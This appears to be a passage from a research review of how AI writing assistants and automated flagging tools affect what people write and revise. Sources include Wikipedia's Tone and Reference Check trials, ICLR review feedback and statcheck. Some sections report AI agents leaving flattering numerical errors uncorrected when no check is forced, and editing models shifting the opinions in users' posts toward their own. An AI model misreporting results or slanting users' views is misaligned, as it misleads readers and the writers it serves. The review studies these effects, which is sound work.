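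By contrast, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that models kept the core content when they polished text, but made writing styles more alike. Their three studies covered more than 880,000 texts. The two findings are compatible, since a text can keep its subject and main points after losing a "perhaps". That loss matters a great deal for detecting overclaims, but it would barely affect a measure of overall similarity.

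### Why writers accept the changes

Writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most writers disliked the idea of an AI making their political views seem more extreme.

The researchers tried three remedies. Warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

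The third remedy worked. The assistant generated several versions, and software trained on readers' ratings chose the one likely to distort the writer's position least, which cut the increase to 3.4 points. However, writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the selected versions also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable. Training an assistant on users' choices may therefore increase the distortion, much as training on winning sales pitches did in El and Zou's experiment.

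Readers also rewarded the distortion. In a game with real money, they entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more, out of 20, to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across and 0.58 pence when it had changed little. Writers who turn down the AI's stronger version may lose some of their readers' trust.

### Checks during writing and afterwards

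If polishing introduces errors, a tool could check the text after every edit or only once the draft is finished. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) compared these options in an experiment with a pre-planned analysis. The writers were AI agents revising research papers, and the check covered only numbers.

PaperAnchor requires the agent to write a short program, called a recipe, for every number it adds or changes. The recipe calculates the value from the study's raw data. After each edit, PaperAnchor reruns the recipe and compares the result with the printed number. If the text gives an accuracy of 84.8% but the recipe returns 81.8421%, the agent gets a message with the line and the calculated value.

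For the main comparison, the researchers planted 138 wrong numbers in 24 draft papers, up to six in each. 96 of the wrong numbers made the paper's own method look better than it was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised every draft in response to an AI review.

| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
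| Audit of the finished draft | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic block on faulty edits | 0 | 19.9 |

The timing mattered less than whether the check was automatic. An audit at the end by Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, removed nearly all the errors, while the optional tool removed hardly any more than having no check. The audit cost more, and it led the writer to change 14 numbers that were correct according to the recipes. Thirteen of those changes came from one dispute in one paper over which models to count.

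Results with the optional tool varied by model. Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one error in seven uncorrected, and Opus, in a smaller test, left none. Nguyen and Bagci did not record whether either model used the tool, so both may simply have worked more carefully than Sonnet. With automatic messages, all three models removed every planted error.

In another test, a note from the "lead author" told Sonnet not to weaken the headline results. Sonnet still corrected every flattering error when the check ran automatically. The instruction may have had so little effect because a recalculated value is harder to dispute than an opinion about wording.

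The experiment also shows why an author should not rely on an AI reviewer's overall score. Three Claude models reviewed papers in which five numbers contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

These results may not carry over to human writers, who could ignore the messages or tire of them. People would also spend more time on false flags, because an agent can quickly check one against its own calculation but a person might need several minutes. In a separate sample of numbers that AI writers had added themselves, the check caught 12 of 13 errors but also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers, so only a third of its flags were right.

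Like statcheck, PaperAnchor would miss the Drug X overclaim, because the numbers in that paper are correct.

### Slanted suggestions on contested subjects

An assistant can change what writers believe as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, which influenced both the opinions in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

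A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. It had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. They wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted toward one answer.

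Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased AI autocomplete suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale. Those who accepted none of the suggested text moved too. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some participants about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

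The way people write with autocomplete may explain the effect. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about their use of an opinionated assistant and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often judged the suggestions before working out their own ideas, then built on what the assistant had offered. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

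A tool that flags a finished draft should have less influence, because the writer has already settled on an argument. Naaman similarly writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. But a flag that comes with a replacement sentence is also a suggestion, and even a flag without one could sway the writer if the tool were stricter with one side of a debate.

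Such a slant can arise without anyone intending it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. All nine shifted the opinions in the posts in a consistent direction on at least some topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions each model expressed when asked directly. On atheism, however, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to push users' posts the other way.

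Small shifts can add up when many people use the same assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent each opinion as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with the AI-edited views of their contacts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of contacts

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. In the simplest version of the model, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way toward a fixed point ν:

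edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves an opinion to 0.53. If the AI edits everyone's posts, opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, nearly three times as far from the starting point. These values are only illustrative, and people in real networks also hear many opinions that no AI has edited.

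Warning users that a tool may be biased is therefore a weak safeguard when the tool checks claims on contested subjects. Its developer could instead test it on pairs of claims that go equally far beyond their evidence, such as one for gun control and one against. If the tool flagged one side's claims more often, that would show it was slanted. Flags that cite a specific result or source would also help, because writers could check the evidence themselves.

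The developer would need to repeat the test after every change to the tool's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model.

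## Do writers revise text that has been flagged?

In the trials that counted revisions, between about a quarter and two-thirds of the people who saw a flag changed their text. None of these trials tested a general tool for misleading claims. The most similar tool is Wikipedia's Tone Check, which flags promotional wording in new editors' drafts. In the trial closest to the subject, journal editors asked authors to remove spin, without using software. The other evidence concerns missing references, vague peer reviews and inconsistent statistics.

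### Tone Check on Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, built Tone Check because promotional wording is common in newcomers' edits. An October 2024 analysis of English Wikipedia, described in the foundation's *Product Analytics*, found that 56% of edits in which newer volunteers added content contained "peacock words", Wikipedia's name for terms of praise such as "iconic". Volunteers reverted 22% of the edits with peacock words, restoring the earlier version of the page, compared with about 15% of those without.

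Tone Check uses a small language model to score new text for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording. A passage triggers a notice if it scores at least 0.8, although the threshold can be set anywhere between 0.5 and 1, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's software documentation, *mw.editcheck.ToneCheck*. The writer can revise the passage, or dismiss the notice and publish the text unchanged.

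In September 2025 the foundation began a randomised trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions. New editors in the test group saw the notices. In the control group, the software identified edits that would have triggered a notice but did not show it, so the foundation could compare similar edits with and without the notice.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks of the test. In the test group, Tone Check appeared in 125 (9%) of the 1,377 published edits that added content. Writers dismissed at least one notice in 57% of the published edits in which it appeared. Dismissals were more common on desktop (64% of edits) than on mobile (39%).

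The 57% is the share of published edits in which the writer left at least one flagged passage unchanged. It includes edits in which the writer fixed other flagged passages, so it overstates how often people refused to change their text. But it leaves out anyone who saw a notice and gave up without publishing. With only 125 edits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 66%.

Few people seem to have abandoned their edits because of the notices. Writers completed 66.7% of the edits in which Tone Check appeared, against 68.3% of comparable edits in the control group, a relative drop of about 2%. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, the plan for the trial, listed a drop of 20% or more as a reason to pause the rollout.

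Tone Check appeared much less often than one would expect from the 56% figure for peacock words. The two figures come from different languages, and a word list also matches harmless uses of a word. The high threshold probably also reduced how often Tone Check appeared. The foundation considered lowering the threshold to reach more edits, but decided against it because changing the model partway through would have made the trial hard to interpret.

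The early figures on reverts were encouraging but uncertain. The revert rate for edits with a notice was 5.3% lower on desktop and 19% lower on mobile than for similar edits in the control group. When writers revised the flagged text, the rate was about half the control rate. That comparison is biased, because people who revise when asked are probably more careful writers to begin with. Volunteers also reverted 24.7% of edits with several notices, against 13.8% of edits with one. The extra notices may not have caused the extra reverts, since a text with several promotional passages is likely to be worse from the start.

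The Wikimedia Foundation planned to expand Tone Check if more of the flagged edits ended up free of biased language and were not reverted, and to pause and investigate if the tool made no difference. The final analysis was due in December 2025. After it, the foundation planned to turn Tone Check on by default for new editors of the three test editions in the week of 23 March 2026. It had done so by May, according to the task list in its *Deploy config change to start the Tone Check A/B Test*, but the rollout to all Wikipedias was still open. The decision suggests that the tool showed some benefit in the final analysis, but not how much.

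Revising flagged text does not always improve it. In June 2025, about 15 English Wikipedia volunteers discussed Tone Check with Wikimedia Foundation staff. According to notes in the foundation's *Editing team/Community Conversations*, one concern was that the tool could push people from obvious peacock words toward subtler bias that neither the model nor other editors would notice. A fall in reverts could therefore mean either that the text has become more neutral or that its bias has become harder to see.

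The foundation also uses the same model in Revise Tone, a tool that picks out passages in existing articles and invites newcomers to rewrite them. In a trial on four Wikipedias in 2026, task completion was 38.7% higher than for the standard copyediting task, with no drop in edit quality, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. Newcomers are evidently willing to fix promotional wording that a tool has found. But they were correcting other people's text, which may be easier than accepting criticism of their own.

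### Reference Check

Reference Check uses a simple rule instead of a language model. If a new editor adds more than 50 characters to an article without a reference and then clicks to publish, the software asks them to add one or explain why they haven't. It does not detect misleading claims or check whether the source supports the text. However, a writer who has to look for a source may discover that the evidence is weaker than the draft implies.

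The foundation tested the tool on 11 Wikipedias between February and April 2024. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports the results for unregistered users and people with 100 or fewer edits. The software randomly assigned half of all users to each group.

| | Control group | Reference Check group |
|---|---|---|
| Published edits that added content | 10,875 | 10,072 |
| Edits with a new reference that volunteers did not revert within 48 hours | 2,061 (19.0%) | 4,275 (42.4%) |

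Some people abandoned their edits when they saw the prompt. The completion rate was 10% lower than in the control group overall, 3% lower on desktop and 24% lower on mobile. The share of edits with references did not rise merely because people without a source gave up. The Reference Check group published 803 fewer edits than the control group, but 2,214 more that had a new reference and survived.

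Writers added a reference in only a little over a third of the published edits where the prompt appeared. False flags do not seem to have been the main reason the others lacked one, since just 6.6% of contributors declined by saying their text needed no reference, the least chosen of the available reasons.

Some of the added references were not good enough to save the edit. The share of edits that had a new reference and survived rose by 23.4 percentage points, while the share that had one and were undone rose by 5 points. Volunteers therefore rejected roughly one in six of the additional referenced edits. A measure of success based only on whether writers complied would have counted these as improvements.

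English Wikipedia ran its own trial in November and December 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* gives separate rates for publishing, surviving and adding a reference. Multiplying them roughly shows what happens to every 100 edits that trigger the prompt, or would have triggered it in the control group.

| Of 100 edits | Published | Published and not reverted | Not reverted, with a new reference |
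|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, no prompt | 94 | 71 | 22 |
| Desktop, prompt | 88 | 68 | 47 |
| Mobile, no prompt | 74 | 42 | 1 |
| Mobile, prompt | 69 | 46 | 23 |

The prompt led to many more edits with references on both mobile and desktop, but it changed the total number of surviving edits much less. That total rose by about four per 100 on mobile and fell by about three per 100 on desktop, where abandoned edits outnumbered those saved from being reverted. The fall in completion was statistically significant, but the fall in reverts was less certain because it was not significant in the foundation's most cautious analysis.

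Wikipedia's Tech News (2026) announced that newcomers on mobile were about 17.5 times more likely to include a reference if they saw the prompt. The ratio is so large mainly because only 2.8% added a reference without being asked, compared with 48.9% of those who saw the prompt. It also excludes newcomers who had already added a source before trying to publish. When the foundation compared all edits in the two groups, whether or not the prompt appeared, the share with a reference more than doubled on mobile, from 22.0% to 47.8%, and rose from 60.5% to 70.6% on desktop. These figures are a better guide to the tool's effect on the encyclopedia because random assignment makes the two full groups comparable.

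The foundation judged the trade-off worthwhile and turned on Reference Check for English Wikipedia in February 2026, completing its rollout to all Wikipedias. It has since released Paste Check, which prompts newcomers to consider whether text they have pasted might breach copyright. In research on 22 wikis, Paste Check reduced reverted edits by 18% relative to a control group.

### AI comments on peer reviews at ICLR 2025

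Unlike Wikipedia's newcomers, who have little experience of writing encyclopedia articles, the peer reviewers advised by ICLR's tool were experts. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's randomised trial, which covered 44,831 reviews. The researchers assigned each paper to one of three groups, in which none, half or all of its reviews were eligible for feedback.

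The system looked for three kinds of problem: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in five steps:

1. Two copies of the model read the paper and the review, and each proposed comments.
2. A third copy merged the two lists.
3. A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and removed any that were superficial or nitpicking, to avoid annoying reviewers.
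4. A fifth paired each remaining comment with the passage it referred to.
5. Automated tests blocked feedback that was unconstructive, badly formatted or merely repeated the reviewer's words. If the feedback failed twice, the reviewer received nothing.

The comments appeared about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them, and the comments were not used in decisions on papers. Reviewers knew that an AI had written the comments.

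Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out 3,521 reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to flag. Even if none of those reviewers revised, the revision rate for everyone selected would be 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, perhaps because they were better organised or had more time.

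Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments written by a language model, or about 18%. Reviewers who revised typically adopted about two in three comments, so the overall rate is low mostly because the large majority changed nothing. The estimate comes from the same model that wrote the comments, although the researchers validated its judgements.

Adopted comments led to different amounts of revision. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer replaced the question with one about Llama 3 on a specific dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Both cases count as adoption, but only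 the first clearly required the reviewer to reconsider what the paper contained.

To find out whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version in 89% of cases. But the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the result applies only to reviewers who take most of the advice. Length may also have influenced the result. Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who judge peer reviews are strongly biased by length.

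The trial has less to do with detecting misleading claims than its second category suggests. The system could flag a reviewer's false claim that a paper had omitted something, but it rarely did, because the researchers required certainty and a quotation of the passage that proved the error. Most of its comments were requests to make a vague criticism more specific.

The effects after revision were small. Authors' replies to reviewers were 6% longer when the researchers had selected the review for feedback, possibly because those reviews gave them more to respond to. Reviewers' scores did not change significantly on average during the review period. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback changed the way many reviewers expressed their criticisms, but there was no clear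 sign that it changed their overall opinion of the papers.

### Requests to remove spin and journals that adopted statcheck

Authors have more reason to comply with an editor, who can reject their paper, than reviewers have to act on an optional AI comment. Yet editors' requests had little effect in the trial closest to the problem of overclaiming, which Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the abstract's conclusion of manuscripts showed no significant benefit*. Editors at the medical journal BMJ Open sent randomly chosen authors a short request to remove spin from the abstract's conclusion when they revised their manuscripts. The other authors went through the usual process.

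Spin remained in 57% of the revised manuscripts whose authors had received the request (31 of 54) and 63% of those whose authors had not (34 of 54), a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the groups were small, the results are compatible with anything from a 24-point reduction in spin to a 13-point increase, so a useful benefit remains possible.

Many authors reworded their conclusions. They did so in 34 manuscripts in the group that received the request and 26 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A reworded conclusion can still contain spin. The Drug X researchers, for example, might respond to such a request by adding "may" and believe they had complied, while still leaving the main outcome out of the abstract.

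The results for statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, were more encouraging. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) studied two psychology journals that had begun using the program during peer review. They matched each with a similar journal that had not, and compared more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values declined much faster at the journals that used statcheck, as did gross inconsistencies, which change whether a result is significant.

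This was a quasi-experiment, so part of the difference may have another cause, such as careful authors preferring to submit to journals that use the program. The study also used statcheck to measure the errors, so it covers only results in a format the program can read. Because it compared published articles, it cannot distinguish authors who corrected a flagged error from those who ran the program themselves before submitting. Either would benefit the journal, but only the first shows that people respond to flags.

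### Why some flags worked better than others

The studies differ in three ways that could affect whether a writer revises: how easily the writer can check the problem, how precisely the flag identifies it, and whether someone who can reject the text backs the flag.

| Flag | Easy to check? | Points to a passage? | Gatekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone Check | No, a matter of judgement | Yes | Volunteers, who can revert the edit | Writers dismissed at least one flag in 57% of flagged edits |
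| Reference Check (2024) | Yes | Yes | Volunteers, who can revert the edit | Surviving edits with a new reference rose from 19% to 42% |
| ICLR comments | Sometimes | Yes | None in practice | 27% revised, against 9% without comments |
| Request to remove spin | No, a matter of judgement | Only to the abstract's conclusion | Journal editor | Spin in 57%, against 63% without the request |
| statcheck | Yes | Yes | Journal | Errors fell faster than at matched journals |

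The clearest improvements came from Reference Check and statcheck, which flag problems that a writer can quickly confirm by looking for a reference or recalculating a p-value. An accusation of spin is harder to settle because the author can sincerely disagree.

This explanation does not fit all the evidence, though. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that people dismissed Tone Check about as often as Reference Check, even though promotional tone is much more a matter of opinion than a missing reference. The effort of fixing the problem may explain why. A writer can delete "iconic" in a second, but finding a suitable source may take several minutes, especially on a phone, even when it is easy to verify that a reference is missing.

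Specific feedback also seems to help, but it is not enough. Authors asked to remove spin had to work out which words were at fault, whereas statcheck identifies the exact result that is inconsistent. The ICLR comments were also specific, yet reviewers ignored more than four in five of them. The subject of the comment made little difference, as reviewers adopted between 14% and 18% of the comments in each of five categories, from requests for clearer figures to requests for additional analyses.

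The spin trial shows that a gatekeeper's backing does not guarantee results either. An editor can enforce a request only if they can tell whether the author has complied. They can rerun statcheck on a revised manuscript, but to check for spin they have to reread the abstract, compare it with the results and make the same difficult judgement as the author. Corrections are therefore easier for gatekeepers to enforce, and for writers to accept, when the problem is easy to check. Software can also enforce rules. On Reddit, a feature called Post Guidance checks drafts against a community's rules before people post them.

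None of these studies varied the three factors separately, and their writers ranged from first-time Wikipedia editors to professional scientists. A better test would randomly assign researchers with manuscripts like the Drug X one to receive different versions of the same warning. One group would get a general request to avoid spin, a second would see the misleading sentence highlighted, and a third would also see the result that contradicts it: "The main outcome showed no significant effect (p = 0.21)." For half of each group, the editor would see the warning too. If the third version worked best even when the editor could not see it, developers would know that showing researchers the evidence matters more than pressuring them.

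## Why do writers dismiss flags or work around them?

Writers often dismiss a flag because it is wrong. They may also dismiss a correct one because the fix takes too long, or because they resent correction from software. Others change a sentence just enough to make the flag disappear, but readers still get the wrong idea.

### False flags on blog posts

RoastMyPost, an experimental website that opened in December 2025, checks blog posts. Authors choose which checks to run. The fact check looks up claims on the web, and the fallacy check compares the argument with a list of common errors in reasoning. Other checks cover spelling, simple arithmetic, forecasts and links. The link check confirms only that a page exists, not that it supports the text.

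The software looks for fallacies by splitting the post into chunks and having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comment on each one. A final pass over the whole post then deletes some of the comments. This is fast and fairly cheap, but a model given only one chunk can't check whether the author defends a claim elsewhere in the post.

Early users reported both real errors and false flags. The tool correctly flagged one author's claim that the layers of a language model work in parallel, when only the operations within each layer do. But the fallacy check flagged the same post's introduction for wild leaps of logic, apparently because the justifications came in the second half, and the fact check raised what the author considered a pedantic objection to a correct summary of a paper. In another user's post, the tool marked the main thesis as false and cited the arguments that the post was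 written to rebut. A third user reported that the fallacy check marked GPT-5 as nonexistent, probably because the model's training data ended too early.

An author can see at once that a flag is wrong, and may then stop reading the others. One user clicked through a series of flags and found almost none that called for an edit. Another got more useful comments by prompting Claude. But a user who tried the tool on philosophical drafts found even its mistakes somewhat useful, because they showed how readers might misunderstand the text.

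The developer replied that it is hard to flag the important errors without flagging too much else, and that for now the tool leaned toward showing too many. That is reasonable if writers examine every flag, because checking a false flag takes a minute and a missed error reaches every reader. It works less well if writers lose patience, as they may when most flags are false.

AI reviewers that make more comments do not always find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers review the papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found 66 of the errors. With more time to reason, it made 512 comments and found 71. The difference of five errors could be chance, but writers would have had about 19 fewer comments to read per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

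Newer tools that read whole papers may also raise fewer false flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on copies without planted errors, and objections to the mathematics were the main source. However, the researchers counted only clear-cut objections, not points open to interpretation, so they might not have counted pedantic objections like the one on RoastMyPost.

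Authors will put up with false flags if the correct ones are valuable enough. In surveys of authors at two conferences who used Google's PAT, more than a third at each did not rate its feedback as mostly factual, and some complained that it wrongly rejected their proofs. Yet Jayaram and colleagues report that 97% at the first conference and 92% at the second would use it again. At the second, 35% said that PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers but only 857 people responded, so the respondents may have liked the tool more than other users did. Authors may also value a flag on an overclaim less than a flag on a broken proof, because an exaggerated conclusion can help a paper get published.

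### How writers take criticism from software

Even accurate criticism can annoy people who consider their work finished. Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers for the ICLR conference who had received AI comments on their peer reviews, and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise their reviews, but only 57% did so. Some of the others found the comments redundant or too general, and one blamed laziness.

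In the interviews, one reviewer complained that the tool was "like a critic" that found fault with a finished draft. Another trusted their own judgement over the AI's requests for more explanation. Several admitted that the comments had made their reviews clearer or more polite but still did not find the tool very useful. They wanted help judging the research, which is the hard part of reviewing, but the AI mostly commented on how they had expressed their judgements.

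More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The correlation was modest (−0.30, p = 0.037), and the researchers tested several other characteristics, so it could be a chance finding. The survey also found no sign that the comments made reviewers feel their reviews were less their own, with answers close to neutral on average. The surveyed reviewers were probably more receptive than most, since a much smaller share of reviewers revised anything in the conference's own trial.

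Authors may be more open to AI criticism than reviewers are. In the survey about AAAI's AI reviews, which drew 5,834 responses, Biswas and colleagues found that authors preferred the AI reviews to human ones more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. People chose whether to respond, so the survey may not represent all authors.

People who consider themselves experts may tire of constant advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which such people became less willing to accept advice from an AI that always offered it. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave none. Annoyance at disagreement does not seem to explain this, since the people who showed the larger decline had met fewer disagreements. If flags have the same effect, a tool could keep these writers' attention by withholding flags when its confidence is low.

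Testers responded more warmly to Wikipedia's Tone Check before its launch. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Conduct usability tests for Tone Check proof of concept* (2025) reports that new and experienced volunteers described the tool as familiar, encouraging and supportive. One liked that it offered "no suggestion of what you should actually be saying", unlike other writing software. Flagging a passage without rewriting it may help writers keep their own voice.

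But people can like a tool and still ignore it. In the later trial, writers dismissed at least one notice in more than half of the published edits where Tone Check appeared. One tester had predicted that people who did not want to be neutral were "just going to ignore it and post it".

The tests also showed a misunderstanding that could lead well-meaning writers to make the wrong correction. Readers were unsure which words had triggered the notice. Experienced readers thought neutrality meant a lack of emotion, while experienced editors understood it to mean that a claim matches its source. A newcomer who shares the readers' definition might change "her stunning victory" to "her decisive victory" without checking whether the source describes a narrow win.

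### Accepting flags that are wrong

Some writers have the opposite problem and accept bad advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, studied this in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones:

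- a theory that was invented or misapplied, with fictitious references;
- an irrelevant source of data;
- an illogical interpretation of possible results;
- a structure unsuited to a proposal.

One group of students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other also had to write a brief reason for every decision. The main comparison covered 129 students.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
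|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

All the students saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, so a general warning was not enough. Students in the first group who accepted everything typically spent less than a minute on all eight decisions.

Having to give a reason helped, but it did not always make students think carefully. They often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a vague remark, such as "extra evidence always nice" for the theory with fictitious references. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Students were best at explaining what was wrong with the illogical interpretation, which they could recognise from the suggestion itself.

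This was a classroom exercise, and scientists might defend their own conclusions more strongly. Still, it suggests that a low dismissal rate doesn't prove that a tool is good, since authors may be accepting false flags too. A checker could ask authors for a short reason before they accept or dismiss a serious flag, but asking about every flag would be slow. Excluding those who accepted everything, students who had to give reasons took about five minutes to decide, compared with two minutes for the others.

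### The wording of a warning

Wikipedia tested friendlier warnings long before it had language models. In 2011, volunteers used a program called Huggle to undo bad edits and send the editors a standard warning. For *Etiquette in Wikipedia*, Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk (2012) had Huggle randomly send either the usual first warning or a new version. Some new versions were shorter. Others were more personal and less accusatory, and acknowledged that the editor had meant well.

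Among editors with at least five previous edits, those who received a short warning kept up more of their earlier activity over the next three days (p = 0.03), as did those who received a short and personal one (p = 0.01). A personal tone alone had no clear effect (p = 0.14).

The evidence is weak. Each group had only 26 to 44 editors, and the researchers chose the three-day period after seeing which period often showed the largest effect. They also left out editors whom Wikipedia later blocked. Three days is too short to show whether newcomers stayed, and the experiment did not measure whether they wrote more accurately. The warnings were also about edits that volunteers had already undone, which probably upset people more than a private flag on a draft would. The result justifies testing short, polite flags but does not prove that they work.

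### Did Reddit's prompts teach people to skirt the rules?

Writers can also learn from a flag how to avoid the next one. Reddit's Post Guidance lets a community's moderators write simple rules about the text of a post, such as requiring every title to end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, the software shows a message and can block the post. An older program, AutoModerator, enforces similar rules after people post.

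*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 test of the feature on 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 communities. The software randomly assigned half of them to see the prompts, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

| Outcome | Change with the prompts |
|---|---|
| Posts submitted | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | +5.8% |
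| Removals by AutoModerator | −34.9% |
| Removals by human moderators, all participants | +2.7% (not significant) |
| Removals by human moderators, only people who posted | +17.7% |

The prompts mostly worked as intended, since more posts survived even though people submitted fewer. The last row is less encouraging, because total removals by moderators barely changed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that some people learned from the prompts how to get around AutoModerator, for example by adding punctuation to a forbidden word, and that human moderators then caught them. They suggest the total stayed about the same because the prompts also persuaded other rule-breakers to give up.

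However, the 17.7% figure comes from comparing different groups of people, because the prompts affected who posted. Suppose that, without prompts, 100 people post. Moderators remove posts by 10 of them, and AutoModerator removes posts by 13 others. If the prompts lead those 13 to give up, moderators still remove posts by 10 people, but now out of 87. The removal rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, an increase of 15%, even though nobody has worked around a rule.

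The real figures fit this pattern closely. If moderators remove 2.7% more posts while people submit 13.0% fewer, removals per submitted post rise by about 18%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the analysis to people who posted could bias it. They could not think of a factor that would undermine their conclusion, but the fall in submissions might be one.

Someone might also add the missing question mark in good faith, get past AutoModerator, and then have a human moderator remove the post for being off-topic, which a simple text rule can't detect.

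The prompts increased removals by moderators more in communities that had relied heavily on AutoModerator (p = 0.03). You would expect this if people were skirting the rules, but also if they were fixing one fault and leaving another. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so this result could also be due to chance. Some people probably skirted the rules, but the experiment can't show how many. Comparing users' drafts before and after each prompt would be a better test.

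Writers need to know what a checker looks for before they can get around it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) told some of 21 writers that software would scan their essays for signs of AI, without explaining what those signs were. These writers' essays did not differ measurably from the rest. The study was tiny and the writers faced no penalty, so this is only weak evidence. A useful flag on a misleading claim has to explain the problem, which helps writers correct the claim but also helps them evade the checker.

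### Misleading readers with true statements

Even a checker that analyzes meaning can accept a misleading revision. For example, a tool might warn the Drug X researchers that their conclusion relies on a secondary outcome. The table shows three revisions that might satisfy a simple check.

| Revised conclusion | Check it could pass | Why it still misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug X may be effective against pain." | Is the wording cautious? | The hedge does not reveal the result on the main outcome. |
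| "Drug X significantly reduced pain at night." | Is every statement true? | The abstract leaves out the main outcome. |
| "Drug X significantly reduced pain at night. The main outcome (p = 0.21) now needs a larger trial." | Does it report the main result? | It implies that the drug works and the trial was just too small to show it. |

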